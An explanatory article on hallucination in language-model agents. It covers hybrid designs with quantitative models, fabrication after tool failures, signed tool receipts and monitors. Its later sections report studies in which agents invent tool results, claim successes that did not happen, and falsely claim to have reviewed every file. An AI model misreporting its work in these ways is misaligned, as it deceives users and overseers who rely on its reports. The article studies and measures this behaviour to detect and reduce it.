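# Hallucination in language-model agents, and whether pairing them with quantitative models reduces it

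## Background: agents, hallucination and hybrid designs

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a statement that a system presents as fact although its inputs, the results of its tools or the world do not support it. Agents work through a task in several steps and then report what they found, so their hallucinations can also be about their own work. One common remedy is a hybrid design, in which a statistical model, formula, rule engine or simulation produces the result and a language model handles the text around it. How much this helps depends on which part of the work the errors came from.

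### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It builds an answer one token at a time. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), writing for life scientists in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, point out that this mechanism produces accurate and invented content with the same fluency, and that nothing in the output reliably distinguishes the two.

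An agent is a language model that works in several steps, calling tools and using what they return. A tool might be a web search, a database or a code interpreter. The model only writes text. When that text has the form of a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

Suppose a bakery owner asks an agent how average weekly bread sales changed between 2024 and 2025. The agent writes a short program that reads the sales file, averages the weekly sales for each year and computes the percentage change. The software runs the program, which returns 412 loaves, 389 loaves and −5.6%. The agent reports that average weekly sales fell by 5.6%, from 412 loaves to 389.

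### False, unsupported and unfaithful statements

Every number in that report comes from the tool. If the agent had added that sales fell because a rival shop opened nearby, the claim would be a hallucination even if it were true, because the run contains no evidence about causes. Writing that sales rose by 5.6% would have contradicted the agent's own tool result. If the agent had quoted an average for 2023 that no program computed, the hallucination would be a fabrication, which means that the agent reports a value or an action that never occurred in its run.

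Researchers used to define hallucination more narrowly. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces a shift in usage, from text that a given source does not support to fluent text that is wrong about the world. Surveys now tend to keep both senses, calling the first a failure of faithfulness and the second a failure of factuality. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary of it stating that the agency rejected the vaccine. A reader can tell that the summary is unfaithful by comparing it with the article, without knowing anything about vaccines.

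False statements also need to be distinguished from unsupported ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) separates statements that conflict with known facts from invented ones, including claims that no available source could verify. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) uses the term "procedural hallucination" when the statements are all true but the model reached them through flawed reasoning or without proper evidence. The claim about the rival shop would be an example if the shop exists.

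A report can also be faithful but wrong. In a hybrid design, a narrative is faithful if it agrees with the model output it describes, whether or not that output is right. Suppose the bakery's file is missing the weeks before Christmas 2025, when sales were high. The report then agrees with the program's output but is wrong about the bakery. A study that scores final answers would mark the report wrong, while one that compares the report with the output would pass it. Papers use "hallucination" for both measurements, which makes their percentages hard to compare.

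### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the habit in two parts, one for each main stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large collection of text. The authors show that errors follow even if that text contains none. Their argument turns the language model into a classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. Where this classifier cannot tell valid statements from errors, the model will also generate errors. The formal result is

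error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible errors, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from calibration, that is, from matching actual frequencies. Birthdays are the standard case. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and pretraining tends to keep δ small. No pattern predicts a birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

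Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help the model's score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives figures for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

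Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is three points at a threshold of 75% and nine points at 90%.

The same team tested the incentive in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They had four leading models answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the safer version lower. When the questions stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, the cautious procedure did better for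 all four models at every penalty tried. The experiment shows which behaviour a scoring rule favours. It does not test whether leaderboards influence development enough to make hallucination persist in released models, though this is plausible.

### What agents add

A chatbot that guesses a birthday makes one false statement, but an agent that guesses early in a run may base ten more steps on the guess. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The agent cannot see the true state of the world, so it keeps a belief state, which is its working picture of the world. It then repeats a loop in which it forms a plan from the belief state and the goal, turns the plan into an action (usually a tool call), receives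 an observation that reveals part of the new state, stores the observation in memory and updates the belief state. In the bakery run, the true state is what the shop sold, the observation is the program's output, and the belief state includes the unchecked assumption that the sales file is complete.

An error can enter at each stage of the loop and become a premise for the next round. The survey accordingly sorts agent hallucinations into reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and, where several agents exchange messages, communication. Execution hallucinations include claims to have completed steps that the agent never performed. The classification is broad enough that perception hallucinations include a robot getting a wrong picture of the room from a faulty camera, which many people would call a hardware fault.

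Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) give a tighter test in *Beyond Final Answers*. A step contains a hallucination if its content is inconsistent with the evidence gathered so far, the task or the agent's assigned role. This covers "referential" hallucinations, in which an agent cites an earlier result that does not exist, and "procedural" ones, such as skipping a required step. Human reviewers applied the test to runs of agents doing industrial maintenance tasks and found at least one hallucination in 153 of 224 runs, or 68%. A language model acting as judge flagged 79%, and its agreement with the humans was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.456, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The rate therefore depends a good deal on the judge and on the definition, which here includes errors, such as skipped steps, that most readers would not think of as hallucinations.

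If errors carry over from one step of a run to the next, fixing the agent requires knowing where they began. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find the responsible step, defined as the earliest one whose correction would make the wrong final answer right. In one example, the agent mislabels three regions, X, Y and Z, in its first step, then passes the wrong labels to a Python program and gets a wrong final answer. The first step is responsible, although the wrong number first appears later. The benchmark contains 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, averaging 7.6 steps. Human annotators marked the responsible step in each of the 443 runs that count as hallucinated.

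With a standard prompt, the best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random choice. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it received the run one step at a time, but this used more than three times as many tokens. Hallucinations in tool use were the hardest to locate, with the five proprietary models averaging 11.6% accuracy. This category includes passing wrong arguments to a tool, which matters for any design that relies on tools for accuracy.

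Liu and colleagues excluded from the benchmark every run on which four language models agreed about both the verdict and the responsible step, and later included all four among the models they tested. This left the harder runs, so 41% probably understates how often the models would succeed on ordinary ones. The benchmark also labels a run as hallucinated when its final answer is wrong, so it counts an arithmetic slip that leads to a wrong answer but does not count a baseless claim in a run that ends correctly. People find the task difficult too, and the annotators' first judgments agreed on the responsible step only 78% of the time.

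Newer models score higher on a newer test. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in recorded agent runs and asked 14 models to find the first bad step. The best score was 76% in English, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 68% in Chinese. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the gap between 41% and 76% does not measure progress. However, the team reports that scores on its benchmark correlate strongly with the detection of natural hallucinations. Deciding whether a run contained any hallucination was still difficult. The best model was right 72% of the time in English, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) uses a more mechanical method. It replaces suspect claims with corrected ones, reruns the agent, and attributes the error to a claim only if the final answer changes from wrong to right.

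### Hybrid designs

Errors are hard to find after the fact, which makes preventing them attractive, but some theorists doubt that full prevention is possible. Cossio summarizes a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate on some inputs, because however much a model is trained, one can construct a set of correct answers that differs from its output somewhere. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample. A system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know", never hallucinates. The disagreement is mostly about abstention, since the proof counts any output other than the one correct answer as a hallucination, which would usually include "I don't know".

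The database with a calculator is reliable because it does very little. A hybrid design tries to keep some of that reliability while accepting questions in ordinary language. An explicit procedure, here called a quantitative model whether it is a formula, a statistical model, a set of tax rules or a simulation, produces the result. The language model works around it. The job has four steps, and the bakery run, a very small hybrid, contains all of them:

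1. Formulation is the choice of which quantity to compute and with which model. The agent chose average weekly loaves. If the owner meant revenue, the run went wrong here.
2. Input extraction turns text or data into the inputs that the model needs. The agent had to pick the right column and the right dates.
3. Computation is the running of the quantitative model, in this case some averaging and a division.
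4. Narration puts the result into words for the person who decides.

Some evidence supports handing over the third step. *How Far Are We?* (2026) compared language models with human experts in a mathematical modelling contest and scored each stage of the work. The language models did best at understanding the problem, and their scores fell steadily towards the later stages of solving the mathematical model, writing the code and analysing the results. A quantitative model can take over the solving, but analysing the results is closer to narration, and most hybrids leave it to the language model.

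Hybrid designs differ from retrieval, the other common way of giving a language model outside support. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, but the language model still has to work out the answer from them. In a hybrid design, a quantitative model computes a result using a procedure that experts can test once, before anyone relies on it. An agent may use both, for example by retrieving a clinical guideline and then running the formula it recommends.

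Neither arrangement removes the need to check. Sharpton and colleagues write that tools relocate the verification problem "rather than dissolving it", because a model can misread a source it has retrieved, and code can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. They also warn of a failure relevant to input extraction. Developers often make a language model fill in a fixed form, with named fields and permitted types of value, before passing the contents to another program. The form makes it much more likely that the field for a patient's weight, for example, contains a number, but the model can still invent that number.

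A small illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are invented. Suppose that formulation succeeds 95% of the time, that extraction succeeds 95% of the time given a correct formulation, and that narration succeeds 95% of the time given that everything before it went right. Computation never fails. The final statement is then right with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

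or about 86% of the time. This assumes that errors do not cancel. With a yes-or-no result, cancellation is easy to imagine: a wrong input turns a yes into a no, and a careless sentence turns it back. If that sometimes happened, the true figure would be a little above 86%.

The benefit of adding a quantitative model depends on how often the language model would get the computation right by itself. If it would be right 95% of the time, a perfect calculator raises the whole chain's success rate from about 81% to about 85%. If it would be right only 60% of the time, the calculator raises the success rate from about 51% to about 85%.

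Some of the remaining errors are also easier to detect than others. Out of 1,000 questions, about 50 go wrong at formulation, another 48 at extraction and another 45 at narration. A check that compares the report with the model's output can catch the 45 narration errors. It will miss most of the other 98, because those reports accurately describe the model's output, even though the model was given the wrong question or the wrong inputs.

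## Agents that invent results when a tool fails

The calculation above does not account for failed computations. A web service can time out, a program can stop with an error, or a database can return only half of its rows. The agent can then report the failure, try another method or make up a result. In several experiments from 2026, researchers broke tools on purpose to see how agents respond.

When tools work, agents rarely add invented results to the output. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks that needed a tool, with tools that returned values contradicting what a model might remember. Depending on the model, between 0.13% and 2.42% of responses added invented information to the tool's output. Models skipped the tool much more often, in about 12% to 29% of the tasks.

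### Failures with and without a signal

For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 requests for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The software forced the agent to call the tool, which returned the same unusable result on every try. The main tests used Google's gemini-2.5-flash and the 688 requests that fell within the tool's stated purpose.

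A larger Gemini model sorted the responses into four classes. If the tool returns the status "ok" and the balance "#Zx!!", an honest report says that the service returned an unreadable value. An unfaithful refusal gives a false reason, such as having no access to balances. A hedged response passes on the string with a warning. A fabrication states a balance without a warning, either an invented figure such as $4,182.30 or the string "#Zx!!" itself. The study's "dishonest rate" combines fabrications and unfaithful refusals.

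That rate was 10.2% with a neutral prompt and 14.1% with a deployment-style prompt, which included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned. The team also tried the prompts that come with three agent frameworks (software kits for building agents). The rate was 12.1% for smolagents, 13.4% for LlamaIndex and 24.7% for CrewAI. The last two figures come from a simpler replay test, so they are not directly comparable with the others. None of the nine frameworks the team audited includes instructions for the agent on what to do when a tool fails.

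The type of fault mattered far more than the prompt. These are the rates under the deployment-style prompt, with 86 requests for each fault:

| Fault | What the tool returns | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Status "error" and an error code | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Status "error" after the time limit | 0.0% |
| Truncated | Status "ok", text that stops before the value | 3.5% |
| Empty | Status "ok", no data | 8.1% |
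| Wrong structure | Status "ok", no field for the value | 14.0% |
| Stale | Status "ok", outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Corrupted | Status "ok", unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Redacted | Status "ok", a placeholder instead of the value | 45.3% |

A language model receives a tool's result as text. If a failed tool returns the status "error", the model only has to repeat that status to report the failure. If the status is "ok", the model has to compare the returned value with the question, infer that the tool failed and contradict the status. The deployment-style prompt makes this harder because it instructs the model to use the returned value and describes no other way to finish.

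The most effective remedy was an added instruction that required the agent to begin with a line giving the retrieval status as either OK or FAILED. This cut the rate of dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%, with 92 responses improving and one getting worse. Instructions that told the agent to check the result but did not name a failure state left the rate at 4.5% or 6.5%. The successful instruction also listed most of the benchmark's faults by name, so the status line may not account for all of the improvement. Because every tool in the benchmark fails, the experiment cannot measure how often the extra line would make an agent reject good data.

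The error signal explains only part of the differences in the table. The two signalled faults also return no value, so the agent has nothing to pass on. An empty result with the status "ok" has no value either, and its fabrication rate was 8%. The rise from 8% to 45% must come from what the tool returns in place of the answer. The highest rates probably overstate the danger, because "the balance is #Zx!!" counts as a fabrication even though few readers would take it for a balance. The average of 14.1% also depends on the mix of faults, six of which carry no signal, and would be lower for tools that mostly fail with clear errors.

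A looser definition of fabrication gives a much higher figure. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) sent four older models empty, null, malformed or incomplete tool results with a success code, and classed 56.6% of 396 valid responses as fabrication. One of these responses said that no profile data seemed to be available for a user, after the tool had returned a null value, which many people would call accurate. Singh also found that when a routine sentence about privacy and data security was added to the prompt, the share of responses that blamed a non-existent policy rose from 0.25% to 3.95%.

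Explicit signals can also fail if the user's request leaves no room to report them. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks that each included a visible failure, such as a missing attachment, and had people label 3,600 responses. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that had not happened. For the first three models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate was close to zero when the request was neutral, urgent or mentioned an expected answer. It was 85.0% when the request forced a choice, and also high when the user wanted the failure concealed. The tasks differed between these conditions, so the wording may not explain the entire gap. Requiring a format with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced the overall rate to 0.8%, which fits the idea that agents need a permitted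 way to report failure.

### Accepting partial data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on tasks longer than a single lookup. Each of the 30 tasks required between two and seven tool calls, and the agents worked with real files and databases and a local web server. The tools failed in nine ways, including timeouts, refused permissions, locked databases, malformed output and partial results. Each task had an alternative route to the right answer.

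Four agents produced 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A run counted as a fabrication if its final answer asserted wrong or unsupported values. This definition is broader than the one used by Sethi and colleagues, since it includes runs where an agent gets good data and then makes an arithmetic mistake. The overall fabrication rate was 17.3%. It was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 18.7% for Llama-3.1-70B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

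Every agent fabricated most often when a tool returned partial results, with a fabrication rate of 38.3%. In one run, a tool returned half of the rows in a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. To check that the returned content was responsible, the team broke the same call in three ways. Agents fabricated results in 35.2% of runs after partial data, about 20% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit statement that the data was unavailable.

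The last figure is well above the near-zero rates for signalled faults in the single-lookup tests. This is probably because an agent with several tools and files can build a wrong answer from other material after one source fails, and because the broader definition counts a workaround that goes wrong as a fabrication.

Kaynar and colleagues call the main mechanism "silent ingestion", in which the agent treats damaged data as valid when it first arrives and calculates from it without retrying or mentioning a problem. In 91% of the runs with a partial or malformed result, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabrication.

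Agents fabricated less often in runs where they retried more. Among the persistent faults, runs in which the agent retried a visibly failing call no more than once had a fabrication rate of 20.7%. With three or more retries, the rate was 7.0%, while 82.2% of runs ended in an honest report of failure and only 10.9% ended correctly. Repeated retries are mainly a sign that the tool made its failure obvious, so the difference does not show that retrying makes agents honest. Partial data looks like success, so runs with that fault mostly fall in the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. When a tool refused access outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% whatever the number of retries.

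The team then added a monitor based on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It gives the agent advice after an error and checks the finished answer, using ordinary code where possible:

1. The code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs, and returns the answer for revision if none of them appears.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, the code recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before any rejection under the first check, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
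4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses the original question.

An earlier version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. Language models also did poorly in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which tested how well they detect false claims of success in customer-service tasks. No judge scored above 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

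The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%, though some of this gain may come from the stronger model's advice during the run. On partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. One reason is that the code recalculates from the same incomplete rows, so in the revenue example it would get the wrong total of $32,000 again. The monitor's step-by-step advice also begins only after an error appears, and in 224 of 324 partial-data runs the monitor never acted. An instruction to report missing data and never invent values reduced fabrication overall, to 13.7%, but it also did not help on partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%.

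### Answers written before the tool runs

In another experiment, tools were available, but in many runs the agent never received a result from them. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools, using 200 runs for ten models and 50 for the other three. The only planned fault was a wrong argument in the first tool call, such as Manchester instead of London. A run counted as fabricated tool use if no tool had returned anything but the answer still stated a result or action that depended on a tool.

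The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are lower bounds, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge identified.

Much of this behaviour came from the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. The model was prompted to write a line naming an action and, once it was ready, a line with its final answer. A harness normally stops the model after the action line, runs the tool and adds the result to the input. This one did not stop the model there, so it could go on to write the final answer it expected to give. The harness checked for a final answer first and, if it found one, ended the run and ignored the action. Of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model called no tool, 462 followed this pattern.

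Both the model and the harness contribute to fabrication, as two models with similar rates show. By the judge's labels, GPT-4o-mini fabricated in 14.5% of its runs and GPT-4.1-mini in 14.0%. GPT-4o-mini made no tool call in 120 of 200 runs and fabricated in 29 of those, while GPT-4.1-mini made no call in only 30 runs but fabricated in 28 of them. A harness that stopped each model after its action line would prevent most of these cases, but GPT-4.1-mini would still be more likely to fabricate when a call was missing for another reason.

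The 42.5% figure therefore applies to a model in one particular harness. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in this harness, and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls, which keeps calls separate from the text of the answer. The choice of model also matters, since fabrication rates in the same harness ranged from zero to above 40%. The simulated tools do not seem to be the cause. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models on 80 different tasks, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

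A test that checks for words shared with a reference text can miss invented results, because an invented forecast for Mumbai still contains the word "Mumbai". On an earlier set of runs without wrong arguments, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% on this kind of test but 5.6% when Gurram checked the tool calls and the values in the answer.

### Training for reasoning

Developers often train models to write out a chain of reasoning before they act. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) found that this training makes models more likely to invent tools or their results. Its benchmark has 296 requests for which the agent has no tool and another 296 for which it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a weather question. The agent should decline every request. When one model without the extra training was asked to use a restaurant-address tool that did not exist, it said it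 had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that needed tools, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes. Before training, the model hallucinated on 34.8% of requests for which no tool was available. The rate rose to 90.2% after training that required written reasoning before each action, and to 41.4% after the same training without it. The authors attribute the difference to the reasoning step. However, the version without reasoning also learned much less. Its score on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the version with reasoning, so the hallucinations may partly reflect how strongly a model has learned to use tools. But training on school mathematics, which involved no tools, also raised the rate.

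The effect was smaller in large models. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% in its standard version to 17.6% in its reasoning version, and Kimi-K2 went from 1.0% to 4.4%. Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the smaller model. After the mathematics training, its activations had changed far more for tool requests than for mathematics problems. But training on tool tasks changed the activations for both by similar amounts, so this pattern is a weak general explanation.

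These results are consistent with the finding that agents report failures honestly when they receive a signal, because neither test gave such a signal. In the requests without a tool, the system prompt said only that the model was a helpful assistant, and the user named the missing tool as if it existed. In the requests with an irrelevant tool, the model had to work out for itself that nothing on the list would help. Both tests therefore resemble the faults with the status "ok", and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) likewise treats the result as a failure to abstain.

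An instruction never to use tools that the prompt did not provide lowered the trained model's rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. This may be because the instruction prohibited something without naming an alternative, whereas the successful status line named one. Heavy training may also make a model less responsive to prompts of any kind. Further training on examples of honest refusals cut the rate to 55.8%, but the model's score on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

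Kaynar and colleagues, however, found evidence that written reasoning can reduce fabrication. When they stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and it rose for all four agents. Their agents had tool output to inspect, and written reasoning gave them a chance to notice that the output was incomplete. The Reasoning Trap tests provided no output to examine, which could explain why the findings differ. A direct test would compare a reasoning-trained model with its original version on the same tasks, with and without an error signal, but neither team did this.

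### Signed tool receipts

A more mechanical remedy is to keep a record of tool calls that the language model cannot alter. In the system described in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software running the tools creates a receipt for each call. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, the number of results, selected facts from the output, and hashes of the input and output, which are short codes that change if the data changes. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, then gives the model the output and the receipt's identifier.

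The model has to attach a receipt identifier to each factual claim and mark whether the claim comes directly from a tool or is an inference. A checker looks up the receipt, verifies its signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt records three, the checker flags the claim. If no receipt has that identifier, the tool call never happened.

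Basu tested the system on 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 clean ones. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 82.3% of inferences presented as facts, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses. Inferences presented as facts are harder to catch because the checker relies partly on the model to label its own inferences. Planted errors are likely to be more clear-cut than natural ones.

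*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) uses signed receipts that record separately whether a tool call ran and whether it succeeded, so a failed call cannot support a claim of success. In a test on 60 live agent responses, the system caught 25 of the 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound responses. The signatures were reliable, but interpreting natural language was harder because the system had to decide which sentences claimed a completed action and which receipt, if any, supported them.

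A claim can correctly match a receipt even if the evidence does not support the claim. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) test matching and support separately in *Actions with Receipts*. Their verifier rejected all 144 receipts with altered contents, such as a changed quotation or a different document version. But it accepted all 16 misleading claims that shared enough words with the source, because its simple test of support only compared words. A stricter test did better on other examples but still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims. The scheme also depends on an honest recorder, because a signature cannot show that the original entry was false.

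Receipts would therefore catch most of the cases in Gurram's experiment where no tool ran. They offer much less protection against a wrong input. When Gurram planted a wrong argument in the first call, the same models failed 286 of 516 tasks that they had otherwise solved. A receipt for the weather in Manchester is genuine even if the user asked about London, so the checker would also have to compare the recorded input with the request.

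The same applies to the revenue total of $32,000. The tool did run, the signature would be valid, and the agent's total agrees with the rows it received. A useful check would need the expected number of rows in the table. If the tool compared that number with the number of rows it returned and reported an error when they differed, the agent would receive the kind of signal it usually passes on. Sethi and colleagues propose making silent faults explicit in this way, but have not yet tested it.

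## Agent reports that misstate the work behind them

An agent can also misreport a run in which every tool worked. A reviewer can often find where the report differs from what the agent did by checking it against the record of the run. A fixed procedure can do more or less of this checking, depending on what the agent misstated.

### Reviews that skip files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents accurately describe how much of a task they did. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks. In each, the agent receives a folder of files and must write a one-page brief that includes how it scoped its review. Three tasks involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a cloud infrastructure configuration (100 files) and a decision on whether to release a payments service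 (221 files). In the other two, the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off, or plans a software team's next round of work from 519 documents. Every folder fits within the proprietary models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so lack of room cannot explain why those models left files unread.

The team planted between one and four defects in each folder. In the infrastructure task, for example, someone has switched off the automatic response to a fraud alarm. In the planning task, a nightly backup reports success although its remote stage has been failing for weeks. The team recorded the exact lines an agent would need to find each defect. They also confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it stopped reporting it once they fixed it.

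A program then compared each agent's tool results with the files in the folder. It counted a file as read if the agent had received at least one line that appears in no other file. This rule is lenient, since the first line of a long file can be enough. For runs with unread files, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's final message and brief with the list of those files. It decided whether the agent had falsely claimed a complete review, had not mentioned the unread files, or had disclosed them.

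Twelve models produced 1,140 runs. Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of them, or 67.9%. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs the report was misleading, meaning that the agent either made a false claim or did not mention the gap. The rate for individual models ranged from 59% to 96%. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Falsely claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Disclosed the gap |
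|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 had almost the same combined rate of misleading reports, about 76%, but Fable 5's were nearly all false claims, while Grok-4.6's were usually omissions. In one fabricated report, from a run of the proof task, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one file but claimed to have read all 240 in full.

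Reports that don't mention incomplete work are harder to classify. In the release task, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true but would probably mislead a reader, because the agent had read from only 136 of them, and compiling a file does not show its contents to the model. If only false claims count as fabrications, the rate is 52.8% of incomplete runs, or 35.9% of all runs.

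These rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. They made the folders large and nested partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91% of the incomplete runs, but this does not show that people would agree with it.

### Unread files and missed defects

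Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects they could have found, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read from every file. Agents that left files unread and did not mention it missed 42.0%. Agents that openly said their review was incomplete missed the most, 76.8%.

The false claim therefore does not seem to make agents miss defects. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the necessary lines and 1.8% when they had not. The pooled figures also mix easy and hard tasks, and honest disclosures were more common in the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. The false claim does affect the user's next decision. In one proof review, Opus 5 told the user that 113 proofs in one folder were unread and called them the main gap. That user can have the proofs checked, but would have had no reason to if the agent had claimed to have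 read everything.

An agent can read a file and still miss the problem in it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, in some runs the model approved it and restated the faulty step in its correct form. In those runs the model also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The researchers suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given.

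They ran 1,200 further trials in which they either required or prohibited subagents, additional agents that take over part of the work. With subagents, the share of runs that read from every file rose from 43% to 67.5%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the runs that were still incomplete, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The paper concludes that delegation does not improve honesty. But because far fewer runs were incomplete, misleading reports fell from 46% to 30.5% of all runs. The runs that remain incomplete despite subagents may also differ from the others, so the two rates for incomplete runs are not directly comparable.

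The researchers suspect, but did not test, that training rewards reports that look complete, much as accuracy scores reward guessing. They note that OpenAI had earlier rewarded a model for admitting failure on impossible tasks, and that the three GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete runs. Determining whether the rate would otherwise have been higher would require a version trained differently for comparison.

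A simple program could prevent many of the false claims. The benchmark already lists unread files without using a language model, and an agent's software could produce the same list before releasing a report. It could then attach the list to the report or send the agent back to read the remaining files. This would correct statements about which files the agent opened and, if the agent did read the rest, would probably uncover more defects. It would not help with the proof that the agent read and repaired without reporting the repair.

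### Overstated results in everyday coding

Reports on ordinary work contain many claims that are harder to check than a list of files. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). The 37.2% figure covers any claim about the work, including explanations of why a program failed, so it is a broader measure than the OverclaimBench rates.

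The team separately analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 11 claims (3.2%) misreported a number. In one of these, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, but the folder contained only 10. A program that counts the files would have given the right total.

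In a more typical case, an agent made a real change that did not have the promised effect. It raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000, then told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. But the page still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default. No arithmetic was wrong, and the record would correctly show the edit. To catch the error, a checker would have to follow the request from the page to the service, or load the page and count the results.

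The 3.2% may understate how common numerical errors are, because the sample contains only errors that users noticed. A developer is more likely to notice a page that does not work than a total that is slightly off. Even so, a calculator would address only a small part of what these users complained about.

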